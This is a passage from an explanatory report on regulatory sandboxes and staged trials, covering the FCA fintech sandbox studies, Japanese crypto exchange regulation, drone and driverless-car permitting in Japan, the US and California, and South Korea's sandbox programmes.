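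The 15% figure is less reliable than it looks. Companies raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the study used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. Statistical models designed for data with many zeros also gave a positive effect, so the effect is probably positive. The estimate for the chance of raising money doesn't have this problem and is the better one to quote. The FCA lists both figures among its achievements in *10 Year Anniversary*, which says sandbox companies are 50% more likely to raise funds than their peers. In a given quarter, about nine in a hundred companies raise money instead of six.

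### A study that found no boost

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), three economists at Oxford's business school, got a different result in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, which also studied the first five cohorts. They matched each sandbox company with one fast-growing start-up in the same industry and founded in the same year. They then asked separately whether sandbox companies differed from their matches and whether sandbox companies changed after entry.

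The sandbox companies had about twice as many employees as their matches and were nearly 5 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter. But they did not raise money more often after entry. The 38 sandbox companies in the fundraising sample raised money in 19.6% of quarters before they entered and 16.2% afterwards. After adjusting for industry and date, the fall was 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the FCA was better at selecting strong companies than at improving them.

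The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Oxford estimate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in each direction, so it is compatible with the 3-point increase that Cornelli and colleagues found, but also with no effect or a harmful one. Hellmann and colleagues think the difference may come partly from the Cornelli study's statistical model, which lets the effect of entry vary with a company's age, its location and its chief executive's gender. Such modelling choices matter a lot because each study covers only a few dozen companies.

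Hellmann and colleagues did find benefits for companies outside the sandbox. When a company entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry two or three quarters later, and more of the industry's other companies raised money a year later. This may be because competitors can copy a solution once the regulator has accepted it. For example, the first regulated British platform for buying small stakes in start-ups agreed with the FCA that investors could qualify by taking short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms knew that the FCA would probably accept the same approach. The result is encouraging but rests on about 20 industries and appears only in some of the quarters tested. The FCA may also have been admitting companies from industries that were about to grow anyway.

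### Selection and the seal of approval

Selection bias creates a false impression of cause when the people or companies who receive something already differ from those who don't. A selective school may have excellent exam results even if its teaching is ordinary. The FCA selects firms that have new ideas, are well prepared and have enough resources to run a test, and investors like these qualities too.

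Comparing early with late entrants removes much of this bias, but probably not all of it. A company applies to the sandbox when its product is nearly ready for customers, which is also when it needs money to launch, so its fundraising could jump just after entry even if the sandbox did nothing. Checking for differences in fundraising before entry wouldn't reveal the problem, because the company had no reason to raise money earlier.

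A better study would compare companies that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed. The FCA turned down about 335 applications in the cohort years and presumably kept records of its reasons. Neither study used rejected applicants as its comparison group. The FCA did so in its own survival figures, but it didn't separate near misses from hopeless applications. Choosing at random which borderline applicants to admit would allow a still better comparison.

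Even if entry does cause investment, investors may be responding to the FCA's decision to admit a company rather than to the help the company receives in the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues think this explains part of the effect. Most of the increase came in the first two quarters after entry, before many companies had finished their tests. Younger companies gained more, and more of the investors were new or American, so the money came largely from people who knew little about the company. Practical help also seems to have mattered, because companies whose chief executive had a legal or financial background gained less.

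A seal of approval is useful if it is accurate. But the FCA stated in its 2019 evaluation that it does not focus on whether an applicant's business is commercially viable or likely to be a profitable investment, so investors may be reading more into acceptance than the FCA intends. The seal could also move money away from equally good companies that didn't apply, in which case the economy gains less than the sandbox companies do. Customers may similarly mistake permission to run a test for a recommendation.

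### Customers and rules

Neither funding study measured whether customers were better off. A company can raise millions, survive for years and file patents while selling insurance that rarely pays out. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability.

Individual tests provide some direct evidence. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tried an app with automatic savings rules, and its users saved around 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. Another company used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa in under an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative. Both results come from single products, and the FCA chose them to show what its sandbox could do. It also reported that every test in the first year followed its standard safeguards, but it published no figures on complaints,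 losses or compensation with that claim.

Later misconduct is an even bigger omission. A test lasts about six months under close supervision, which gives companies a strong reason to behave well. They may be more tempted to mislead customers or neglect security later, when growth slows and the case officer has moved on. In 2019 the FCA thought its support might encourage better conduct but acknowledged that it had too little evidence to claim this. Researchers could compare complaints and enforcement cases for former sandbox companies with those for similar companies that never entered. The FCA is well placed to provide the data because it supervises both groups.

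The FCA does seem to have learned from the tests. Of 135 product ideas accepted by 2019, 52 used shared digital ledgers like those behind cryptocurrencies, and the FCA used this experience in drafting guidance on which cryptoassets fell under its rules. It also saw banks refusing accounts to whole categories of sandbox company, some of which could not run their tests as planned. It is less clear whether the rules got better as a result. Guidance can remove doubt for companies without making customers any safer, and the FCA might have learned the same things from ordinary meetings. (Whether the companies in the sandbox also pull the rules in their own favour is a separate problem.)

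Evidence from other countries is likely to be thinner. Hellmann and colleagues counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021, and Britain's had the most participants. Even 56 companies are barely enough to estimate an effect on funding, so ten would almost certainly be too few. A 2019 report for the UN's special advocate for inclusive finance, cited by Cornelli and colleagues, warned that sandboxes were "not always the answer" for companies trying to reach people without bank accounts. A regulator with few staff and few applicants may do more good by answering companies' questions or fixing an unclear rule for everybody than by running a sandbox.

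### Cryptocurrency in Japan

Japan's cryptocurrency exchanges were not in a sandbox, but they provide a record, missing from the sandbox studies, of large customer losses and the regulator's response. Since April 2017, exchanges have had to register with the Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's financial regulator, under a law on payment services. Parliament passed the requirement after the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that lost hundreds of thousands of bitcoins. To avoid shutting down an existing industry, the law let exchanges already in business keep trading while the FSA considered their applications.

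Coincheck was one of these. In January 2018 thieves stole about ¥58 billion (over $500 million) of the cryptocurrency NEM, which Coincheck had kept in a wallet connected to the internet. Coincheck later repaid its customers from its own funds. Before the theft it was a bit like a company in a sandbox, since it was operating before it had passed the full checks. But its customer numbers were not capped as they are in the FCA's tests, so one security failure affected about 260,000 people.

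The FSA then inspected other exchanges, ordered improvements and suspended some of them. In October 2018 it also gave the industry a formal role by certifying the association now called the Japan Virtual and Crypto assets Exchange Association, which writes rules for its members, inspects them and can discipline them. This association is in a much stronger position than the e-scooter operators' association, which has no power over companies that don't join. Under later amendments, the FSA can refuse to register an exchange that neither joins the association nor adopts equivalent rules. The industry can therefore update technical standards quickly while the regulator decides which exchanges may operate.

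Thefts continued. In September 2018 the registered exchange Zaif lost about ¥7 billion. Since 2020 exchanges have had to keep at least 95% of customers' cryptocurrency offline and cover the rest with cryptocurrency of their own. But in May 2024 thieves took about ¥48 billion in bitcoin from DMM Bitcoin, another registered exchange. Investigators blamed North Korean hackers who had got in through a supplier of wallet software. Customers recovered the value of their holdings, but the exchange closed. The authorities had tightened the rules after each failure, and the attackers found a different weakness. It is hard to say how many thefts the stricter rules prevented.

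In July 2026 Japan's parliament moved cryptocurrency from the payments law to the law that governs shares and other securities. The maximum penalty for trading without registration will rise from three years in prison and a ¥3 million fine to ten years and ¥10 million, according to *Japan enacts bill to boost crypto assets regulation* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News. The law also bans insider trading. The change should take effect within a year of the vote, according to AsiaOne's *Japan to recognise cryptocurrency as 'financial assets', NHK says* (2026).

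The higher penalty for unregistered trading would not have applied to Coincheck or DMM Bitcoin, since both were operating legally at the time of the thefts. The new law mainly responds to a change in how people use cryptocurrency, which parliament had regulated as a way to pay for things but many people now buy as an investment. In METI's terms this is the outer cycle, in which a government reconsiders the purpose of a rule as well as its details. Japan took nine years to do this, and by then the exchanges had millions of customer accounts.

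## What have trials of drones and driverless cars shown?

When a product fails in a financial sandbox, the company can often repay its customers, but a drone or a driverless car can kill somebody who never agreed to take part in a trial. Regulators have therefore mostly allowed these machines in stages, starting with small numbers in quiet places. The results are fairly good, and on city streets the best-studied driverless taxis injure people much less often than human drivers do. But one company gave regulators an incomplete account of a serious crash, and another company's cars repeated a dangerous mistake five months after a recall for it.

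### Japan's four drone levels

Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) classifies drone flights mainly by whether the pilot can see the drone and whether people are underneath. The levels below follow MLIT's *Categories for UAS operation in Japan* and the ministry's later slides.

| Level | Type of flight | Typical use or place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In sight, under manual control | Filming, bridge inspection |
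| 2 | In sight, flying automatically | Crop spraying, land surveys |
| 3 | Out of sight, over unpopulated areas | Remote islands and mountains |
| 4 | Out of sight, over populated areas | Carrying cargo |

Since 2015 operators have needed permission for riskier flights, such as those at night, out of the pilot's sight or over densely populated districts. Level 4 flights became possible on 5 December 2022, when a revised aviation law took effect. The drone needs a first-class certificate, for which inspectors check its strength, structure and performance, and the pilot needs a first-class licence. The ministry must also approve each flight after reviewing the operator's risk assessment. The rules are lighter for less dangerous flights. If the operator keeps people out of the area below, a pilot with a second-class licence can usually fly a drone with a second-class certificate without seeking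 permission each time.

Few companies have used Level 4. MLIT's *無人航空機に係る制度及びエリア単位でのレベル４飛行の取組状況等について* (2026) lists eight rounds of flights between March 2023 and February 2026. In the first, Japan Post carried a parcel from a post office to a house in Okutama, in the mountains of western Tokyo. Later flights took medicine to a nursing home and groceries to homes on an Okinawan island. Companies mostly chose villages and islands, even though they had permission to fly over populated areas. The eight rounds cover 19 days in total, and all used the same model of drone. The ministry compiled the list from press releases, so it may have missed some flights, but regular Level 4 deliveries are still rare.

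In December 2023 the ministry added an intermediate category, Level 3.5. Under Level 3, operators had to keep people away from the route with assistants or signs, and drones had to pause before crossing a road. Posting assistants along the route removed most of the benefit of delivering by drone. Under Level 3.5, a licensed and insured pilot can instead use the drone's camera to check that nobody is below. By the end of January 2026, 152 operators were using Level 3.5. They delivered newspapers in Hokkaido, inspected infrastructure and looked for illegally dumped rubbish.

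Level 3.5 has been the more useful reform so far, even though it allows less. Level 4's strict conditions may be right for flights over a crowd, but 19 days of flying provide hardly any evidence on whether they are too strict or too loose.

The ministry has learned from the few flights that took place. In late 2025, operators in Fukushima and Nagasaki made the first Level 4 flights approved for a whole area instead of a fixed route. They counted people and vehicles at the busiest places to estimate the danger on the ground. The ministry tested whether mobile-phone data could replace this tedious counting, found that the data did not match the counts, and decided that operators could not yet rely on it. It has also been cautious about letting one pilot fly several drones. Guidelines from March 2025 limit each pilot to five, assuming that a human has to watch them all, and the ministry plans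 to revise the limit as trial results come in.

Drone operators in Japan must report injuries, property damage and collisions with aircraft, according to a presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The Cabinet Secretariat's *ドローンに関する分野別KPI・KGI* counts 87 accidents in the year to March 2026 among 369,265 registered drones, a rate of 0.024%. As with e-scooters, there is no figure for how much people use them. Many registered drones are probably flown rarely, so the accident rate per flight could be much higher than that percentage suggests.

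### Waivers and risk scores

The United States has relied more on exceptions for individual operators. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced general rules for small drones that required pilots to keep the drone in sight, fly by day and avoid flying over people. Operators could apply for a waiver by explaining how they would control the danger. In 2018 the federal government also chose ten state, local and tribal governments for a pilot programme, in which they worked with companies on deliveries, inspections and other flights. Nine completed it in 2020, and eight of those joined its successor, BEYOND.

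Waivers let the FAA gather experience before it changed a rule for everybody. This worked well for night flying, the most common reason for a waiver. Since 2021, pilots with suitable training and lights on their drones have been able to fly at night without one. The FAA took much longer over flights beyond the pilot's sight, and only proposed general rules for them in August 2025, nine years after the waivers began. In the meantime, each operator had to make its own case for a waiver, which is easier for a company with a legal department than for a farmer who wants to check a distant field.

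European regulators use a scoring method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which a group of national aviation authorities developed. The operator first scores the ground risk, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Precautions such as a parachute can lower this score. The operator then scores the air risk, based on the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two scores together place the operation at one of six assurance levels, and at higher levels the operator needs stronger evidence that its drone, crew and procedures are safe.

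In the version of SORA that the EU first adopted, for example, a drone up to a metre across that flies out of its pilot's sight has a starting ground score of 3 over sparsely populated land and 5 over a populated area. If the operator has an adequate emergency plan, takes no other precautions and flies in quiet airspace, moving the flight from countryside to town raises the assurance level from II to IV. If the final ground score is above 7, the operator can't use SORA and needs certification closer to that for crewed aircraft.

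Scoring is more predictable than waivers because two operators with the same drone and route should get the same result. But the result depends on estimates, especially of how many people are below during the flight, which phone data could not provide in Japan. The systems also overlap, since MLIT's guide to area-wide Level 4 flights recommends that applicants use a Japanese adaptation of SORA. Under any of these systems, an operator must provide more evidence before it can put more people at risk, so the earliest failures tend to happen over fields and forests.

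### Driverless vehicles in Japan

The engineering body SAE International has a separate scale for driverless vehicles, which also includes a Level 4. A Level 4 vehicle on this scale drives itself under set conditions, such as a particular route or speed, without needing a human ready to take over. Japan has allowed Level 4 services on public roads since 1 April 2023. The transport authorities approve the vehicle and the conditions in which it can drive itself. The operator also needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police and can suspend the permit.

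The first service to get one was in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture. In May 2023, small electric carts began carrying passengers along about two kilometres of a former railway line at up to 12 kilometres per hour. The carts followed a guide wire under the path, and one person in a control room could supervise three of them.

On 29 October 2023 a cart bumped into a bicycle parked beside the path. Nobody was hurt, but the operator stopped the service. Investigators found that the developers had not trained the cart's image-recognition software on enough pictures of bicycles without riders. Engineers retrained it, and the carts returned in March 2024.

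The operator could suspend the service for four and a half months over a minor collision because few people depended on the carts. The low speed and fixed route also made the fault easier to find and much less dangerous. But for the same reasons, Eiheiji provides little evidence about driving in city traffic. Later permits have covered harder conditions. In February 2025, for example, a mid-sized bus began a Level 4 service in the city of Hitachi at up to 40 kilometres per hour, on a busway mostly free of other traffic.

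### Arizona and the Uber crash

From 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, invited companies to test self-driving cars on public roads without a special permit. The ride-hailing company Uber sent cars there in December 2016, after California cancelled the registrations of 16 of Uber's test cars because it refused to apply for a permit.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It relied on the operator in the driver's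 seat, who was streaming a television show on a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anybody, mainly blamed the operator's inattention. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. It recommended that Arizona require companies to explain, before testing, how they would manage the risk of inattentive operators, and have independent experts review the answers. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but Arizona had no routine for scrutinising tests before they began.

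California's rules might not have saved Herzberg, because they also allowed tests with a human at the wheel, and a trained operator can still look at a phone. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 under the same light rules as Uber, without a similar crash during development. But Arizona had to rely on each company's own caution, which was inadequate at Uber.

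### California's staged permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment (public use). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company can carry passengers and charge fares. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies hold a permit to test with a driver, six have received one to test without a driver, and only three have received one for driverless deployment. Some of the companies that got no further probably ran out of money rather than failing on safety.

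Permits are also limited by area. Waymo got the state's first driverless testing permit in 2018 and restricted the cars to five towns around its headquarters (Hawkins, 2018). It needed the DMV's permission to expand. Seven years later, its deployment area included the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and much of Los Angeles, and in November 2025 the DMV added more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo still needed the other regulator's approval for its updated passenger safety plan, which CPUC (2026) granted in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

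Having two regulators slows expansion, but it doesn't guarantee that either will catch a problem. Both had approved Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, by the summer of 2023.

### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

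On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a law firm that later investigated for the company, but nobody at the meeting mentioned it. The staff had planned to rely on a video of the crash to show it, and the law firm thought that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended at the first stop. It found out about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise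 had also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It considered the cars unsafe for the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The CPUC also suspended the permit it had issued, and Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide two days later. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash, and its chief executive resigned.

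The fines came later and were small. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for its false report under a deferred prosecution agreement. These total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It never carried passengers without a driver again, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. METI's study group had proposed a similar penalty, the loss of certificates, for companies that refuse to co-operate.

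### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo has published an analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes involving serious injury or death were 95% less common.

The Waymo figure includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo increased the figure for human drivers to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. But the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day.

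A study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the main finding. It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they extend to 2026 and leave out crashes without injuries, so both results could be right.

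There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on city streets. Waymo doesn't yet make the same claim for deaths alone, because they are too rare for a meaningful comparison. It also leaves freeways out of the claim, because its cars have driven much less on them.

A good record may also not carry over to the next software update. Waymo's analysis combines miles from many versions of its software. In September 2025 one of its cars slowed for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the resulting recall to software released from 20 August and replaced by 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Unlike one human driver's bad habit, such a fault could affect every car running that software at once.

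### Closed lanes and the freeway bar

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. According to Quartz (2026), its cars failed to respond properly to closed construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Similar incidents followed in California on 18 May. Waymo paused freeway rides that month, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because, according to NHTSA (2026), their software might let them enter a closed construction zone and keep driving. The cars returned to freeways in July with updated software.

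The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while workers removed debris from a crash. According to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. A spokesman called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

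Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, it also issued two recalls on the same day, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for vehicles failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

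Waymo's cars are barred only from California's freeways. The company still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, although some journeys now take longer and cost more. To return to the freeways, it must give the California DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

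These findings are consistent with Waymo's 82% figure, which covers injuries on city streets. But a low injury rate there is poor evidence about the danger to workers repairing a freeway at night behind traffic cones.

### What made correction possible

Driverless cars fail in public, and a crash leaves a damaged vehicle, often an injured person, and footage filmed by bystanders. Regulators therefore don't rely entirely on the company to learn of an incident, although the Cruise case shows that they may need it to establish exactly what happened. The DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits, and it didn't have the full video for the first half of that time. It acted against Waymo within six days of the first November incident, partly because it had known about the problem since May.

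Reporting rules help reveal less visible crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The requirement gives regulators and researchers a common set of records, and it allowed prosecutors to charge Cruise over its omission. But the rules leave out failures that don't cause a crash. The Verge describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. A delay like that might cause a patient's death without appearing in the car's crash record.

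The DMV could also act without proving a crime or waiting for a new law, because the companies needed its permission to keep driving. And once it acted, the cars could actually stop. Waymo operates its own fleet and can update or park every car. Japan's transport ministry had no such option with the faulty e-scooters sold online, since the sellers couldn't find all the owners. (Frontier AI may not be as easy to withdraw.)

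Because Waymo's permit limits where its cars can drive, the DMV could remove freeways from it and leave the rest of the service running. That must have been an easier decision than shutting down the whole company. California has since made area limits faster to use. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, emergency officials can order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that disobeys may lose some or all of its permit.

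These advantages have limits. California's authority ends at the state border, so it could keep Uber's unpermitted cars off its own roads but could not stop them from going to Arizona. Waymo's pause in other states was voluntary. The public also did not learn of the DMV's freeway order until six days after the department issued it, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

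The most worrying gap is in deciding when a fault is fixed. In the summer of 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides, told regulators about the problem, filed a recall and updated its software. That is roughly what a regulator would want from a responsible company, but three Waymo cars still drove into a construction zone in November. Nobody died, so the DMV got a second chance to demand better evidence before letting the cars back.

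## Can regulators learn fast enough from trials?

California learned of Waymo's trouble with closed lanes from incidents that hurt nobody, and it could act within days. Regulators usually learn more slowly. South Korea has approved more than 2,000 sandbox projects, and where the government later changed the relevant rule, it usually took more than a year. Trials can reveal frequent faults, but even a fast regulator cannot use a trial of reasonable size to show that a disaster is rare enough to accept.

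Regulatory learning means turning experience of a product into better rules. A trial yields data, the regulator understands the data, the government changes the rule, and other companies can then follow the new rule without a trial of their own. If any of these steps fails, the public has borne the risk of a trial for little benefit. South Korea completed all the steps with shared kitchens, which several food businesses use together. According to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Approves 156 Projects Following ICT Regulatory Sandbox*, the trials provided evidence of safety, the government revised the rules, and such kitchens could then operate as ordinary businesses.

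### South Korea's two thousand approvals

South Korea opened its first sandboxes in January 2019, and six ministries now run eight of them, for fields such as finance, transport and information technology. Companies use them heavily, partly because Korean law tends to forbid whatever it doesn't expressly allow. A company can ask which rules apply to its product, get an exemption for a trial, or get a temporary permit to sell it. Exemptions and permits have normally lasted two years and could be extended for two more.

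*Socio‑Technical Transitions* (2025), a statistical study of all eight sandboxes, counts 2,136 approvals up to August 2025. It reports that the government has finished changing the relevant law or standard for 1,374 of them, and sorts these by how long the change took.

| Time from approval to rule change | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 195 | 14% |
| 6 to 12 months | 141 | 10% |
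| 12 to 24 months | 325 | 24% |
| 24 to 36 months | 216 | 16% |
| Over 36 months, or no change yet | 497 | 36% |

The study's definition of the last row includes rules that nobody has changed, so the number of approvals followed by a completed change could be anywhere from 877 to 1,374, or 41% to 64% of the total. The study also cites a count of only 372 rule changes by January 2025, after 1,737 trial exemptions. The count is lower partly because a new rule can cover several approvals. In the information technology sandbox, 57 projects had led to changes in 33 regulations by September 2021. At that ratio, 372 changes would cover about 640 approvals, so some of the gap remains unexplained. The number of changed rules is the better measure of learning, since a regulator learns little from the tenth company with the same exemption.

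Any of these figures is a big improvement on April 2020, when the government had finished changing the rules for only nine of 227 approved projects, according to Lee's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation*.

In the 2025 study, rules changed faster when news coverage of a technology grew and more slowly when more people searched for it online, while companies' patent filings had no clear effect. These are correlations, and journalists may write more about a reform that is already coming. The study also didn't measure how good each trial's evidence was, so it can't show whether a well-run trial changes a rule sooner than a badly run one.

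### Where the chain breaks

Some trials never yield useful data. According to *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026), a column by a patent attorney, the South Korean government issued common operating guidelines for its sandboxes in 2025 because the same problems kept recurring. Officials attached excessive conditions to trials, the measures of success were unclear, and changes to the law came late. If the measure is unclear, a delivery robot might complete 10,000 safe trips without anybody agreeing on whether that is enough. Excessive conditions can be just as wasteful, because a trial that requires a human escort doesn't show how the robot behaves alone. The guidelines evidently did not solve the problem, since the Ministry of SMEs and Startups was still restricting the use of conditions unrelated to a company's business in June 2026, according to *South Korea clarifies conditions on regulatory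 sandbox exemptions to ease burden* (Boo, 2026).

CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), which collects the views of academics, officials and practitioners, includes a more basic criticism. One contributor objected that a sandbox typically has no research question or hypothesis, so it isn't a scientific experiment. A simple remedy is to require each applicant to state the question its trial will help answer. In a similar approach, South Korea's government now picks some projects itself and then recruits companies to run them, according to Asia Economy's *Government Officially Launches 'Planning-Type Regulatory Sandbox' for Task Discovery*.

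Officials also have to agree on how to classify a product. In May 2026 a start-up applied to test an AI care robot, and four months later ministries were still discussing whether it was a medical or welfare device, according to *Care Robots* (Yun, 2026). Ministries took more than a year to resolve disagreements over a telephone service from KT, a large telecoms company, even though the law sets a 30-day limit. The 30 days begin only when a company formally submits its application, and much of the waiting happens before that.

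The weakest step is turning trial results into law. The government has no duty to finish changing a rule before a company's exemption runs out. Lucentblock, a platform for buying small stakes in buildings, entered the financial sandbox in 2021 and had to extend its exemption because the permanent rules were late. Home-sharing, a business model more than ten years old, still operates under trial exemptions.

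Even after parliament changes the law, products tested in a sandbox may be slow to enter the ordinary system. *Fintech 2026* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators passed amendments in December 2025 to let companies issue securities recorded on shared digital ledgers under the general law. Nine months later, *증권가 혁신 실험 뜸해졌다···샌드박스 지정 1년 새 80% 급감* (노, 2026) still listed delays in bringing these securities into that system among the reasons for a slump in trials. Securities firms had received 13 sandbox approvals so far that year, 80% fewer than in the same period of 2025.

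Unless a rule changes, other companies need their own exemptions to benefit. Yun describes ministries repeatedly approving near-identical projects, such as urban storage services and electronic general meetings for redevelopment schemes. These approvals add to the total, but the government learns little from them. The information technology sandbox approved 51 projects in 2024, 45 in 2025 and only eight by July 2026. Some of that decline could be good news, because companies don't need exemptions from rules that have already changed. But demand for changes to rules on AI was rising at the same time, which suggests that companies still face obstacles and have lost faith in the sandbox.

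According to South Korea's Financial Services Commission, 436 of the 1,059 financial services approved by April 2026 had reached the market. Financial technology companies received 56% of approvals in 2019 and 7% in 2025. The commission now plans to give the successful ones a faster route to a full licence.

The government is trying to fix the process, although some of its remedies could make delay easier. Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Accelerated and Startup Criteria Eased* (2025) reported that reviews would be faster and exemptions longer from 2026. Longer exemptions protect companies like Lucentblock, but they also let ministries put off the permanent rule. In August 2026 Prime Minister Han Seong-sook promised to make revising the law mandatory and to open a single support centre for applicants. Lee Won-woo, a law professor at Seoul National University, thought a single application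 desk would be meaningless unless somebody had the authority to settle disputes between ministries.

In October the government described a bill that would let companies in special regional zones choose from more than 320 regulatory exemptions. *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* (김, 2026) reports that officials had not counted how many were new. Among the other reforms announced that day, most of those requiring changes to the law had not yet been drafted.

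### A trial that became a general rule

South Korea's clearest recent success is in AI. Developers train self-driving cars and delivery robots on street video, which shows faces and number plates. Because privacy law restricted use of the original footage, companies such as Kakao Mobility and Woowa Brothers could train their systems on it only under sandbox exemptions.

On 20 August 2026 parliament amended the Personal Information Protection Act to let developers use personal data that they collected lawfully, if data without names or other identifying details won't do and the project serves a recognised public need. Developers must also take stronger precautions. They will still need permission from the Personal Information Protection Commission, but under a permanent law with the same conditions for everybody. The amendment takes effect six months after it is promulgated.

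Many of the people affected by these trials never agreed to take part. In May 2026 the science ministry allowed an AI system for treating severe injuries to collect video in trauma rooms without asking patients beforehand, because many arrive unconscious. The developers must seek consent afterwards and remove identifying details. In July a service that detects the voices of known telephone fraudsters also received an exemption. 권 points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers did not apply to a sandbox, and argues that companies should test access controls, false alarms and stopping conditions as seriously as performance.

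Performance is much easier to test than the risk of leaks. A few months of driving may show whether original footage makes a robot better at avoiding people. Leaks should be rare, so a year without one at a few companies is weak evidence about what will happen when hundreds of companies hold such footage.

### Sandboxes as a way to learn about AI

Some academics argue that governments should judge AI sandboxes mainly by what regulators learn, and less by investment or new products. A government can't guarantee innovation, but it can design a trial around a question it needs to answer. Where an AI law already exists, as in the EU, a trial can show whether a vague duty such as human oversight works in practice. Trials can also inform the first rules in countries without such a law. Colombia's sandbox, for example, helped produce the country's first official guidelines on data protection and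 AI.

This argument is stronger for advanced AI because developers know much more about their systems than officials do. Macrae and Ansell, who observed a British sandbox for AI in medical diagnosis, concluded that the regulators were committed to learning because they were aware of how much they didn't know. Contributors to the CybeRights Center note wanted trials of AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own, to test when a human can still step in. They also wanted a record of who changed the system at each stage, which matters because a trial's results apply to the version tested.

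The note reports a strong consensus that cost or difficulty alone does not justify weakening a rule. It also concedes that governments have adopted sandboxes in many areas of law "without much replicable proof of their effects".

### What a clean record can prove

Even if officials understood everything and ministries acted immediately, a trial would still have the same statistical limit that made Japan's small scooter trials so uninformative about accidents.

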